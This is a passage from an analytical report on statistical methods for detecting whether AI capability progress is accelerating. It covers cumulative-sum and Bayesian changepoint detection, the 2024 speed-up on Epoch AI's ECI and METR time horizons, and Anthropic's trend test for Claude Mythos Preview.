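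### Looking for a "jolt"

*Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) suggests testing for something subtler than a change of slope, namely whether acceleration is itself increasing. If *C*(*t*) is capability at time *t*, its first derivative is the rate of progress and its second derivative is the acceleration. Orban calls a positive third derivative a jolt. The method smooths the scores, fits a curve, estimates its derivatives and looks for a period in which the third derivative stays positive.

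Whether growth counts as a jolt depends heavily on the scale. Ordinary exponential growth, e^(*kt*), has the third derivative *k*³e^(*kt*), which is always positive, so steady exponential growth counts as a jolt on an unlogged scale. It does not on a logarithmic scale, but there the criterion fails to detect important changes. If the rate of progress doubles once and stays there, the third derivative is zero both before and after the break, and it is also zero if the rate rises by the same amount every year. Orban acknowledges that a positive third derivative is not enough to show that doubling times are shrinking.

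Noise is the other difficulty. The simplest way to estimate a derivative is to subtract neighbouring scores, and each further derivative means subtracting again. Every subtraction combines more errors. If each score has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the errors grow as follows:

| Quantity | Formula | Standard deviation of its error | Range in the invented scores | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
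| Gain | *C*ₙ − *C*ₙ₋₁ | 1.4σ | 1 to 7 | 4 |
| Change in gain | *C*ₙ − 2*C*ₙ₋₁ + *C*ₙ₋₂ | 2.4σ | −5 to 4 | 0 |
| Change in that change | *C*ₙ − 3*C*ₙ₋₁ + 3*C*ₙ₋₂ − *C*ₙ₋₃ | 4.5σ | −9 to 8 | 0 |

More frequent scores do not solve this by themselves. Halving the time between scores doubles the error in a yearly rate calculated from neighbouring scores and multiplies the error in the third derivative by eight. Smoothing over a longer period reduces the noise, but it needs more data and can blur or create the pattern the analyst is looking for. Orban therefore suggests that researchers might register their smoothing settings in advance. Orban also suggests using benchmarks with at least five years of scores, which is longer than Epoch AI's public index covers.

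The paper tests its detector only on simulated data. With low noise, the detector found 95% of jolts and raised false alarms in 5% of series without one. With high noise, the figures were 85% and 15%. If 100 of 1,000 noisy series contained a jolt, the detector would find 85 of them and raise 135 false alarms among the rest, so 61% of its alarms would be wrong. With the same share of jolts and low noise, about a third of its alarms would still be wrong.

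## Raising an alarm while data are still arriving

Retrospective tests are designed for a complete data set, but a series that tracks AI progress grows with every release. Rerunning the test each time raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an analyst knows the baseline and repeatedly tests, at the 5% level, whether the average gain since monitoring began differs from it. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 5% after one test, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty.

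The chance of a false alarm rises each time a test is repeated on new data. In *Monitoring Structural Change*, Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996) point out that a test designed to be run once will, if repeated indefinitely, signal a break that does not exist with probability one. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, which implies that a running total of random errors eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of its standard deviation.

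Repeated checks are less likely to cause a false alarm when the threshold is far above normal progress, like the fivefold threshold Anterola and colleagues propose. If the error in each gain has a standard deviation of about 3 points, a twofold version of the same rule would give a false alarm in about 12% of ordinary quarters, making at least one more likely than not within six quarters.

### Page's cumulative sum

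Sequential methods set the false-alarm rate for the whole period of monitoring instead of for each test. The earliest came from factories. Walter Shewhart's control chart raises an alarm when a single measurement falls outside set limits. As Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) explain in *Quickest Change Detection*, this rule ignores all earlier measurements and can therefore be slow to detect small changes. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence instead:

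*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ln[*f*₁(*x*ₙ)/*f*₀(*x*ₙ)]), with *W*₀ = 0

Here *x*ₙ is the latest gain, and *f*₀(*x*ₙ) and *f*₁(*x*ₙ) are its probability densities at the old rate and the faster rate. A gain raises the sum *W* if it fits the faster rate better than the old one, and lowers it if it fits the old rate better. The alarm sounds when *W* reaches a chosen level. Because *W* never falls below zero, years of ordinary progress cannot delay detecting a later acceleration.

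Suppose a company normally gains 3.75 index points a quarter, close to the recent pace of the ECI, and an acceleration would double this to 7.5. The noise in each gain is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. The logarithm is then proportional to the gain minus 5.625, the midpoint between the two rates, so the analyst can keep the sum in index points:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ − 5.625)

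In these invented data, the rate doubles at the start of quarter 9.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 8 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 2 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 4 | 12 | 5 | 11 | 5 |
| *W* | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 11.9 | 11.3 |

The alarm sounds in quarter 11, the third quarter of faster progress, if the alarm level is 4 points, and in quarter 13, the fifth, if the level is 8. Both delays are close to the average for their alarm level.

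| Alarm level | Average delay | Average time to a false alarm | Chance of a false alarm within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2.8 quarters (8 months) | 23 quarters (6 years) | About 40% |
| 8 points | 4.9 quarters (15 months) | 145 quarters (36 years) | Less than 10% |

The delays are for the least favourable case, in which *W* is at zero when the acceleration begins. At the lower level, two quarters with gains of 8 by chance are enough to cause a false alarm. The higher level avoids most of these false alarms but takes about six months longer to detect a real doubling. A Shewhart chart with the same rate of false alarms as the higher level would take about nine quarters on average to detect the doubling, nearly twice as long.

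These figures apply to one company. An analyst watching five companies separately at the lower level could expect a false alarm from one of them about every 14 months. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) reviews the literature on monitoring several series at once.

### The price of fewer false alarms

How much delay does a given protection against false alarms cost? Lorden (1971) answered this in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, much of his early work on detecting changes came out of collaborations with the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages for NASA. Lorden judged a method by its average delay in the worst case, meaning the least favourable date for the change and the least favourable data before it. If γ is the average time to a false alarm, then when false alarms are very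 rare, no method can do much better than

delay ≈ ln γ / *D*

where *D* is the average evidence that each new observation provides once the change has happened. Lorden showed that Page's method approaches this limit, and Veeravalli and Banerjee cite a later proof that it is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion. This holds only if the analyst knows both rates and the noise, and if the errors are independent.

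In the example, *D* is the squared change in the rate divided by twice the squared noise, or 3.75²/(2 × 3²) = 0.78 per quarter. The formula gives delays of 4.0 and 6.4 quarters for the two alarm levels. These are overestimates, because the formula is accurate only when false alarms are rarer than they are here. It better predicts how much the delay grows as false alarms become rarer. Making them ten times rarer adds ln 10/0.78, or about 3 quarters.

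*Robust Quickest Correlation Change Detection in High-Dimensional Random Vectors* (2024) cites a result from Lorden that gives a simple way to choose a safe alarm level. A level of ln β, on the original logarithmic scale, guarantees an average of at least β observations before a false alarm. This guarantee is very cautious, because the guaranteed average for the 4-point level is only about 5 quarters, whereas the true average is 23.

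### Errors in successive gains are correlated

The calculations so far treat the errors in successive gains as independent, which they are not. If one model's score is 2 points too high by luck, the gain up to that model is 2 points too large and the next gain is 2 points too small. When all the noise comes from independent errors in the scores, successive gains have a correlation of −0.5.

This makes false alarms rarer, because a lucky gain in one quarter tends to reverse in the next. If all the noise in the example were of this kind, the average time to a false alarm would rise from six years to eight or nine at the lower alarm level, and from 36 years to several centuries at the higher one. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would set the alarm level too high and wait longer than necessary.

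Other errors can make neighbouring gains positively correlated. If the index gradually shifts towards benchmarks that suit one company, that company's gains may be overstated for several quarters in a row. A correlation of only 0.3 would make false alarms at the higher level several times more frequent. Analysts should therefore estimate the correlation and choose the alarm level by simulating series with similar errors. A dozen past gains allow only a rough estimate, so analysts should run the simulation with several values of the correlation.

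### When the baseline is only an estimate

Page's method also assumes that the analyst knows the old rate. In practice the analyst estimates it from a limited history, and any error in the estimate affects every later comparison. Chu, Stinchcombe and White developed methods for this situation. The analyst fits a regression to a historical sample, then raises an alarm if the deviation of new data from it crosses a boundary that widens over time. The boundary keeps the total chance of a false alarm at, say, 5%, however long monitoring continues.

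Horváth and colleagues (2007) describe one version, which adds up the differences between the new observations and the regression's predictions. In its simplest form, it raises an alarm when the total, divided by the standard deviation of the noise, lies further from zero than

*c* √*m* (1 + *k*/*m*)

where *m* is the number of historical observations, *k* the number of new ones, and *c* a constant that sets the false-alarm rate. The boundary widens with *k* because a small error in the baseline adds up over time.

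For a 5% rate, *c* is about 2.24. With twelve quarters of history and a noise of 3 points, the boundary starts at about 23 points and widens by nearly 2 points a quarter. A doubling adds 3.75 points a quarter to the total, so the alarm would typically come after about 13 quarters, even if the acceleration began on the first day of monitoring. The formula is only approximate with so little history, but it shows how much detection is delayed by requiring a low false-alarm rate for all future time. A more general form of the boundary is narrower at first and so detects early changes sooner. In simulations, Chu and colleagues found that the delay depends on the size of the change, the signal-to-noise ratio and how long after the start of monitoring the change occurs.

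Anytime-valid tests provide a similar guarantee. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) uses them to monitor social media posts for evidence of AI's effects on society. If the error rate is set at 5%, the chance that such a test ever gives a false alarm is at most 5%, even with unlimited data. The analyst can therefore look at the results after every release.

A simple anytime-valid test multiplies the likelihood ratios *f*₁/*f*₀ from the first quarter onwards and raises an alarm when the product reaches 20. Unlike Page's sum, the product has no floor. In the invented data, eight ordinary quarters reduce it to about 0.002. After six quarters at the doubled rate it is still only 0.2, which means the data as a whole still fit the old rate better. Page's method had detected the acceleration by then, but it will give a false alarm if monitoring lasts long enough.

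### Estimating when the last change happened

Bayesian methods calculate the probability that a change has happened instead of a running sum. The analyst first has to state how likely a change is in any given quarter. If that chance is constant and the rates before and after the change are known, raising an alarm when the probability passes a threshold gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, credit this result to Albert Shiryaev.

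Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, address the more realistic case in which nobody knows the new rate in advance. Their method estimates the run length, which is the time since the last change. With each new observation, the run length either grows by one or drops to zero (*Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals*, 2023). The method keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates them all according to how well each predicted the new observation.

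For the invented gains, suppose the rate has a 5% chance of changing each quarter, and each new rate comes from a normal distribution with mean 5 and standard deviation 3.

| After quarter | Chance that the last change came in quarter 9 or later | Chance that the rate has never changed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 32% | 49% |
| 13 | 51% | 33% |
| 14 | 44% | 38% |

The method gives a weaker signal of a change than Page's sum because it allows for many possible rates, including slower ones. The date is also uncertain. After quarter 13, the most likely date for the last change is quarter 11, at 18%, followed by the correct date, quarter 9, at 16%. Assuming that changes are more common would raise the values in the first column, so analysts should publish how common they assume changes to be and show the results under other assumptions.

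Bayesian online changepoint detection assumes that observations between changes are independent and come from the same distribution. It therefore suits gains in scores better than the scores themselves, which rise even when progress is steady. A single unusual gain can also look like a change. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) extends the method to data with outliers, and a similar extension might help separate a one-off jump in AI capability from a lasting acceleration.

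### Simulating an acceleration in AI

The most direct evidence on how quickly analysts could detect an AI acceleration comes from a simulation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues. In a typical run, 600 models appear at random dates between 2020 and 2030. Their capabilities rise at a constant rate that doubles at the start of 2027, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 units. Thirty benchmarks get harder at a steady pace. Each model takes a random quarter of them, and the simulation keeps only scores between 5% and 95%.

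The detector estimates each model's capability from these scores, then fits two lines to the frontier models' estimates, choosing the breakpoint itself. It reports an acceleration if the ratio of their slopes exceeds a threshold.

When noise was moderate and every model accelerated, the detector found a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on the delay, which became 4.1 times longer on average when noise rose from half the base level to four times that level. The size of the acceleration made little difference, and a fourfold acceleration took slightly less time to detect than a twofold or an eightfold one. This may be because the benchmarks do not get harder any faster after 2027, so models that improve eight times as fast soon score above 95% on most of them.

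In simulations where the rate never changed, the detector still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. This false-alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. At the average rate, an alarm can multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most about 2.6, so Ho and colleagues recommend using the detector to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. The paper does not report how much longer detection would take with a higher threshold.

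It is also unclear which settings produced the results. The main text describes accelerations of 2, 4 and 8 times, affecting either 25% or all of the models. The appendix lists accelerations of 2.5 and 5 times and gives the smaller share as 10%. The appendix also lists between 40 and 120 models a year, but the paper does not report how the number of models affected the delay.

### How realistic is the simulation?

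Some of the simulation's assumptions match the real data well. The paper's data set has 179 models, mostly from 2023 to late 2025, which is about 60 a year, as in the simulation. Real models average 7.4 benchmark scores each, and simulated ones take 7 or 8 tests. The base level of noise equals one to two months of progress, similar to the error implied by Epoch AI's interval for Gemini 3 Pro.

The simulation makes detection too easy because it has too many models near the frontier. All 600 simulated models lie close to the main trend, but many of the 179 real ones are small or cheap models well below the frontier. By a rough calculation, the simulation would produce at least a dozen record-setting models a year, about twice the rate implied by Epoch AI's list for late 2024 and early 2025. The simulated detector also has seven years of steady progress to estimate the old rate, whereas the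 public ECI starts in 2023 and its trend has probably changed once already.

The simulation also uses normally distributed noise, but three of the four tests that Ho and colleagues ran on the real data rejected that assumption. If large errors are more common than the normal distribution implies, false alarms may be too. Epoch AI's summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more continuous than the simulated one, and that detecting it would then require methods designed for that case.

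Ho and colleagues call their detector "fairly *ad hoc*" and suggest that sequential testing might make it more reliable. Nobody seems to have published a sequential monitor for AI capability trends yet, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still lists the lack of real-time warning indicators as a gap. Researchers do use sequential methods on other AI data. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies Page's method to a language model's output to detect when it starts making things up. Each token, or piece of text, provides about 3.5 units of evidence, more than four times what a quarterly gain provides in the example above, and a model can produce hundreds of tokens in seconds.

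### What limits the speed of detection

The delay depends on the noise, the size of the change and the number of informative releases. How much each of them matters depends on the type of error. If each score has its own independent error, the gap between the scores and the old trend keeps growing while the errors stay the same size, so each new score provides more evidence than the last. For *n* frontier scores a year, a score error of σ and an extra slope of Δ points a year, the time needed to collect an amount of evidence *b* is roughly

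*T* = (6*b*σ² / (*n*Δ²))^(1/3)

If the errors accumulate from one model to the next, evidence grows only in proportion to time, and the noise and the size of the change matter much more.

| Change in conditions | Effect on delay, independent score errors | Effect on delay, accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the noise | 1.6 times as long | 4 times as long |
| Half the extra slope | 1.6 times as long | 4 times as long |
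| Twice as many releases | 0.8 times as long | No change |

The formula for independent errors agrees well with the simulation. It predicts that multiplying the noise by 8 would multiply the delay by 4, and Ho and colleagues found 4.1. It also predicts a delay of two and a half months for their base case if *b* is 5, which means the scores are typically about 150 times likelier at the new rate than at the old one.

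On the real ECI, with six frontier models a year and a score error of 2.1 points, a doubling of the trend from 14 to 28 points a year would take about six months, or three frontier models, to detect. A 50% acceleration would take about nine months. These estimates are optimistic because the formula assumes that the analyst knows the old trend exactly and has a score for each model on its release date.

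Companies could detect an acceleration sooner by also scoring unreleased models. Ten times as many scores would cut the detection time from six months to less than three if their errors were independent. Models from the same company scored on the same tests probably share some errors, so the reduction would be smaller.

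## The 2024 speed-up as a test case

The ECI and METR's time horizon both began to rise faster in 2024. We now have about two years of later scores, so we can check the explanations people gave for the change and work out how soon the tests in the last two sections could have detected it.

### What the data show

Besides simulating an acceleration, Ho and colleagues ran their detector on real scores. The detector placed a break in April 2024, when the slope of capability rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of their twofold threshold, so it did not count as a detected acceleration. Under their formula for converting capability into time horizons, the two slopes correspond to doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months.

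Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to ECI data from December 2021 to December 2025, a period with 17 record-setting models. The lines met on 8 April 2024, with a slope of 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 after it. When Epoch AI resampled the data, 90% of the ratios of the later slope to the earlier one fell between 1.3 and 3.1, and 90% of the break dates between March 2023 and August 2024.

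This is good but not overwhelming evidence of a break. The Akaike criterion favours two lines over one by 13.5 to 1, and the Bayesian criterion by 5.7 to 1. Correcting for the small sample reduces the Akaike ratio to about 2 to 1. The published results also imply an F statistic of about 10 at the best break date. This narrowly exceeds the 5% critical value in Andrews's table, which lies between 8.68 and 9.71 for a search this wide.

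The time horizon shows a similar pattern. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al.) found that it doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, but every 143 days among models from 2024. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was well above the long-run trend (p = 0.006). Kwa and colleagues concluded only that the trend "may have accelerated".

| Analysis | Date of the change | Before | After | Ratio |
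|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | April 2024 | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, ECI to December 2025 | 8 April 2024 | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 |
| Epoch AI, ECI to September 2026 | September 2024, the first reasoning models | 6.4 points a year | 14.2 points a year | 2.2 |
| Kwa and colleagues, time horizon | 2024, chosen rather than fitted | Doubling in 207 days | Doubling in 143 days | 1.45 |
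| Epoch AI, METR's time horizons | October 2024 | – | – | 1.4 |

### Why the dates and sizes differ

METR's unrounded doubling times give a ratio of 1.45. People often describe the result as a change from seven months to four, which gives 1.75. The 1.45 figure is probably too low, because the 207-day baseline trend includes the fast models of 2024 and 2025 and so already reflects part of the change.

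The size of the speed-up on the ECI is uncertain mainly because the old rate is uncertain. The four earliest record-setting models in Epoch AI's data came out within about three months, between December 2021 and March 2022, but their scores range from 104 to 119, a spread equal to almost two years of progress at the old rate. Epoch AI reports that excluding models from before 2023 does not substantially change its conclusions. But the series then starts with GPT-4, which other models barely surpassed for a year, so the old rate looks very low.

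The dates differ mostly because analysts fitted different shapes. In its update of September 2026, Epoch AI sorted models by type instead of by date. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the trend line for reasoning models was already 4.7 points above the line for the others, a lead of about nine months at the old rate. Two joined lines cannot represent a jump like this. To pass close to both groups of models, the steeper line has to start too early. The reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the other one in February 2024, seven months before anyone released a reasoning model. We would therefore expect a fitted break in spring 2024 even if nothing changed until September.

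The best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Over the next twelve months, the best score among non-reasoning models rose by 11 points, ending with GPT-4.5. Progress in non-reasoning models may therefore have sped up too in the spring of 2024, for example because companies were already using reinforcement learning to improve the models' programming. Or GPT-4 may have been so far ahead in 2023 that its rivals needed a year to catch up. The scores are too imprecise to tell which explanation is right, since the 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 121 to 130.

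Errors in the data matter less. Epoch AI's earlier data listed a single score of 132 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, dated May 2024. The later data list two versions, one from May that scored 127 and one from September that scored 133. Correcting this in the earlier analysis moves the best-fitting break by only a few weeks and raises F from 10 to about 12.

### Epoch AI's comparison of four measures

A break in one index might come from how its designers built it, so Epoch AI used four measures in its April 2026 report. It compared how well eight kinds of curve forecast later values of the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

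Epoch AI also prepared each data set in four ways. One version contained every model that set a record on release, another contained only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other two turned the records into daily series. The broad conclusions were the same in all four. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, while a single straight line predicted best on WeirdML.

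These three results are not independent. The ECI includes all three benchmarks in the mathematics index: MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and a mock version of the AIME, a competition for American school students. METR's tasks are separate, but they are mainly programming and related technical work, which companies have worked hard to improve their models at, as they have with mathematics.

The WeirdML result is also weaker than it looks. The data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, and the first forecasts start in January 2025, after the change on the other measures, so the test had little chance of detecting a break in 2024. Epoch AI also suggests that WeirdML may show no break because it gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. If that is the reason, progress did speed up, but mainly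 on the kinds of work that companies trained their models to do.

### Four explanations, checked against later results

The simplest explanation is that reasoning models began a lasting period of faster progress. Since September 2024, every model to set a record on the ECI has been a reasoning model, and their scores have risen in a straight line at about 14 points a year. This fits a lasting change and is hard to reconcile with a one-off jump. But several changes happened within the same few months, including more computing power per answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning, and the trend cannot show how much each contributed.

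A second possibility is that the faster pace was a temporary gain from scaling up reinforcement learning from a very low base. Suppose reinforcement learning uses 1% of a company's training compute, and the company multiplies that amount by ten every six months while its total compute only doubles. The share rises to 5% after six months, 25% after a year, and 100% before eighteen months have passed. From then on, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total. Progress should therefore fall back towards its old pace, perhaps in 2026 or 2027.

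The ECI shows no sign of this slowdown up to June 2026. From o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, the record rose at 14.8 points a year. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rose at 14.9, so anyone who expected a clear slowdown by then was wrong. The slowdown could still come, or another source of progress, such as help from AI in research, could have replaced the fading one. The trend so far would look the same in either case.

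*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 paper that fits S-curves to time horizons, suggests that a plateau may be near. Its simplest version fits a single S-curve to 15 frontier models, the latest from November 2025, and puts the midpoint on 6 June 2025. The mean squared error was 27 squared minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the paper notes that this comparison is unfair because METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, not to the minutes themselves.

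An S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at its midpoint, so a midpoint in June 2025 implies a ceiling of twice the level reached that month. METR's estimates at the time were 91 minutes for o3, released that April, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, which puts the ceiling between three and four hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, contradicted the single curve within days of the paper's appearance. The estimate is about 12 hours, and even the lower end of its interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

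The version with two curves, one for base models and one for reasoning, is harder to test. It places the midpoint of the reasoning curve in June 2026, and its forecasts hardly differ from METR's until July. By then METR's chart could no longer show which forecast was more accurate, because METR had warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The ECI offers a partial check. In the data that Epoch AI retrieved on 1 September 2026, no model had beaten the record of 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 set on 9 June. The trend line had reached 164.5 by mid-August, but the record was still inside Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval, which began at 161.2. The shortfall is therefore not clear evidence of a plateau. Two earlier records had also stood for longer, 96 days in late 2024 and 104 days in early 2025, both during the fast period. In November, METR found that Anthropic was improving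 its models at nearly twice its earlier pace, which also counts against a plateau, at least at that company.

The last explanation is that the acceleration is an artefact of measurement. The strongest candidate is the flat region between 2 and 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian identified in METR's tasks. This region could make steady progress look like a speed-up followed by a slowdown.

The horizon instead grew more slowly while the frontier was in the region than afterward. On METR's original estimates, the frontier had entered the region by March 2023, when GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and reached its upper end in October 2024, when an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about 30 minutes. The horizon doubled every 7.8 months on average between those two models, then every 4.0 months from the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

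Nguyen and Fithian give another reason to doubt that the flat region caused the bend. Their statistical model estimates each AI's ability without converting it into human time. After they rescaled these abilities to fit METR's chart, the points were almost identical to METR's. The bend therefore does not depend on converting ability into human time.

An artefact that explained the speed-up would have to affect the ECI too, and the two measures mainly share an emphasis on work that computers can check. It is therefore quite possible that the measures overstate how much AI in general sped up, but not that the acceleration is only an artefact.

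### What analysts could have known at the time

Epoch AI published enough data to reconstruct how the evidence built up. The next table shows the F-statistic and slope ratio for the best-fitting acceleration when its joined-line analysis is repeated using only the models released by each date.

| Models released by the end of | Record-setting models | Largest F for an acceleration | Slope ratio |
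|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 10 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| March 2025 | 11 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| June 2025 | 14 | 7.2 | 2.1 |
| August 2025 | 15 | 8.6 | 2.0 |
| October 2025 | 16 | 8.2 | 1.9 |
| December 2025 | 17 | 10.0 | 1.9 |

The estimated ratio stayed at about 2 as data accumulated, but it gradually became harder to explain by chance. The F statistic first exceeded Andrews's 5% critical value in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro was released. This was fourteen months after the first reasoning models and nineteen months after the fitted break.

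In September 2024, the same test would have found a slowdown instead of a speed-up, with the strongest break in spring 2022 and an F of about 9. An analyst could have seen that o1-mini was a large step. On the current index, it scored 6.6 points above the previous record, a gain in twelve weeks that would have taken about a year at the old rate. But an analyst can't tell from one model whether a step is a single jump or the start of a faster trend. Time horizons would not have helped either, because from GPT-4 to o1-preview they had doubled about every nine months, more slowly than the long-run average.

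By March 2025, whether the data showed an acceleration depended on the start date the analyst chose. A series starting in December 2021 still showed no significant acceleration. In a series starting with GPT-4, F was above 40, but the fitted slope went from less than 2 points a year to more than 20. Progress had sped up, but this estimate of how much was far off. Time horizons were just as sensitive to the start date. The average doubling time from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet was seven months, exactly the usual pace, and the trend looked faster only if the series started in 2024. METR raised the possibility of a faster trend when it introduced the measure that month, which was about as much as the data could support.

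By December 2025, an analyst could have reported an acceleration on the ECI with reasonable confidence, and Ho and colleagues had published their estimate of the break. METR's chart supported an acceleration less clearly. On 18 December, its longest horizon was 162 minutes, for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the horizon had doubled only about every nine months since o3. An analyst could have concluded that the fast period was over. The next day METR added Claude Opus 4.5, at 289 minutes, and the doubling time since o3 fell to 4.4 months. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from under 2 hours to over 20 hours.

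Even then, specialists remained unsure. When Cotra made forecasts for 2026, Opus 4.5 still had the longest measured time horizon, and it seemed unclear whether time horizons were really growing faster than their long-run trend. Cotra allowed for the possibility by raising the median forecast for the end of the year from somewhat under 20 hours to 24. By February, Opus 4.6 had covered half the distance from Opus 4.5's time horizon to that forecast.

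All of these reconstructions make the analyst's task easier than it would have been at the time, because they use scores from late 2025. In September 2024 neither measure existed, so an analyst would have had to compare individual benchmarks, many of them close to saturation.

The real delay of fourteen to nineteen months is more than four times the two to three months in Ho and colleagues' simulation. One reason is that their detector allows far more false alarms. Another is that the simulation includes years of clean scores from before the change, whereas in Epoch AI's data for 2025, the 90% interval for GPT-4 alone spans 18 points, or more than two years of progress at the old rate. The last section's estimate of about six months to detect a doubling on the real ECI assumed that the analyst knew the old trend exactly, which nobody did in 2024. The next acceleration should be easier to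 detect, because the scores since September 2024 are more precise and lie close to a line.

### A real break that AI research did not cause

The 2024 speed-up is almost certainly real, but AI systems doing AI research are a very unlikely cause. In April 2024, the best models had time horizons of less than ten minutes on METR's tasks, and o1-preview reached 22 minutes in September. Such systems could help a programmer with small pieces of code, but could hardly have doubled the output of a research company. New training methods devised by people are a much better explanation. Even a large and lasting break is therefore not enough to show that AI is automating research.

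The 2024 break also affects every later test. Between August 2025 and June 2026, the ECI record rose at 14.9 points a year. That is 2.3 times the rate for non-reasoning models, but only 1.05 times the rate for reasoning models since September 2024. The larger ratio mostly reflects the 2024 speed-up. An analyst who looks for a single break in all the scores since 2022 will probably find the 2024 break again, whatever has happened since. To detect a newer acceleration, the analyst has to allow for at least two breaks or start the series in September 2024. Starting in September 2024 leaves only 13 record-setting models up to September 2026, but they follow one trend and provide a much better baseline than anyone had in 2024.

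## Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

In April 2026, Anthropic had to judge from a single new model whether AI progress had accelerated, a constraint that analysts looking back at 2024 did not face. Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the company's earlier trend, and its system card was the first in which Anthropic formally tested whether that trend had changed.

### Anthropic's test

The test uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Anthropic copied Epoch AI's method and took most of the roughly 300 models from Epoch AI's public data, then added its own results. Most of the hundreds of benchmarks are internal. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the two sets of scores are only weakly linked, and an AECI of 160 is not equivalent to a public ECI of 160.

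For each Claude model, Anthropic kept only the setting with the highest score, and it dropped models that did not beat their predecessors. It then fitted one line to the models before a breakpoint and another to those after it, and divided the second slope by the first. It repeated this with the breakpoint at each of the three frontier models before Mythos Preview. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The table shows the fits that produced those two values.

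| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 points a year | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 points a year | 67.4 points a year | 4.3 |

Anthropic also repeated the calculation without certain groups of benchmarks and models. In one part of the system card it calls the ratio relatively stable under these changes, but in another it says the size of the bend "varies significantly". Anthropic also ran a walk-forward test to check whether every model had looked like a break when it was new. This is the right question, but Anthropic published no results from the test.

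The error bars on Mythos Preview's score were large because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it, but they may still have been too small. Anthropic calculated them by refitting the AECI 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these selections share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would across independently chosen sets. For a simple average, the spread among such selections is only half the real uncertainty from the choice of benchmarks. The AECI is more complicated than an average, but its error bars are probably too small for the same reason.

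### Why one model gave such a wide range

Mythos Preview came out 61 days after Opus 4.6. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the second line covers two months and has only one new model to fit. The line can pass through that model whatever its score, so a good fit is no evidence that the slope is right. Each point of error in the new score changes the slope by 6 points a year, and a 3-point error changes it by more than the old rate.

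The choice of breakpoint matters even if the scores are exact. Suppose the newest model lies *J* points above the old line, which rises by *r*₀ points a year, and the breakpoint is *T* years earlier. If the new line starts on the old one and runs straight to the newest model, then

slope ratio = 1 + *J*/(*r*₀*T*)

Anthropic gave values for *J* and *r*₀ nine days later, in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7. The line through Anthropic's eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 now rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it.

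| Breakpoint | Slope ratio for a model 5.8 points above the line |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, 61 days earlier | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.5, 134 days earlier | 2.2 |
| One year earlier | 1.4 |
| Two years earlier | 1.2 |

All four ratios are for the same model and score. They differ because the formula spreads 5.8 points over different lengths of time. They also differ from Anthropic's own ratios, partly because the old slope had fallen from 15.7 to 13.6 in nine days.

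The release date has a similar effect. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the ratio is 3.6, but it would have been 2.4 if Anthropic had released the same model a month later and 7.0 if it had done so a month earlier. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, so a different date was quite possible.

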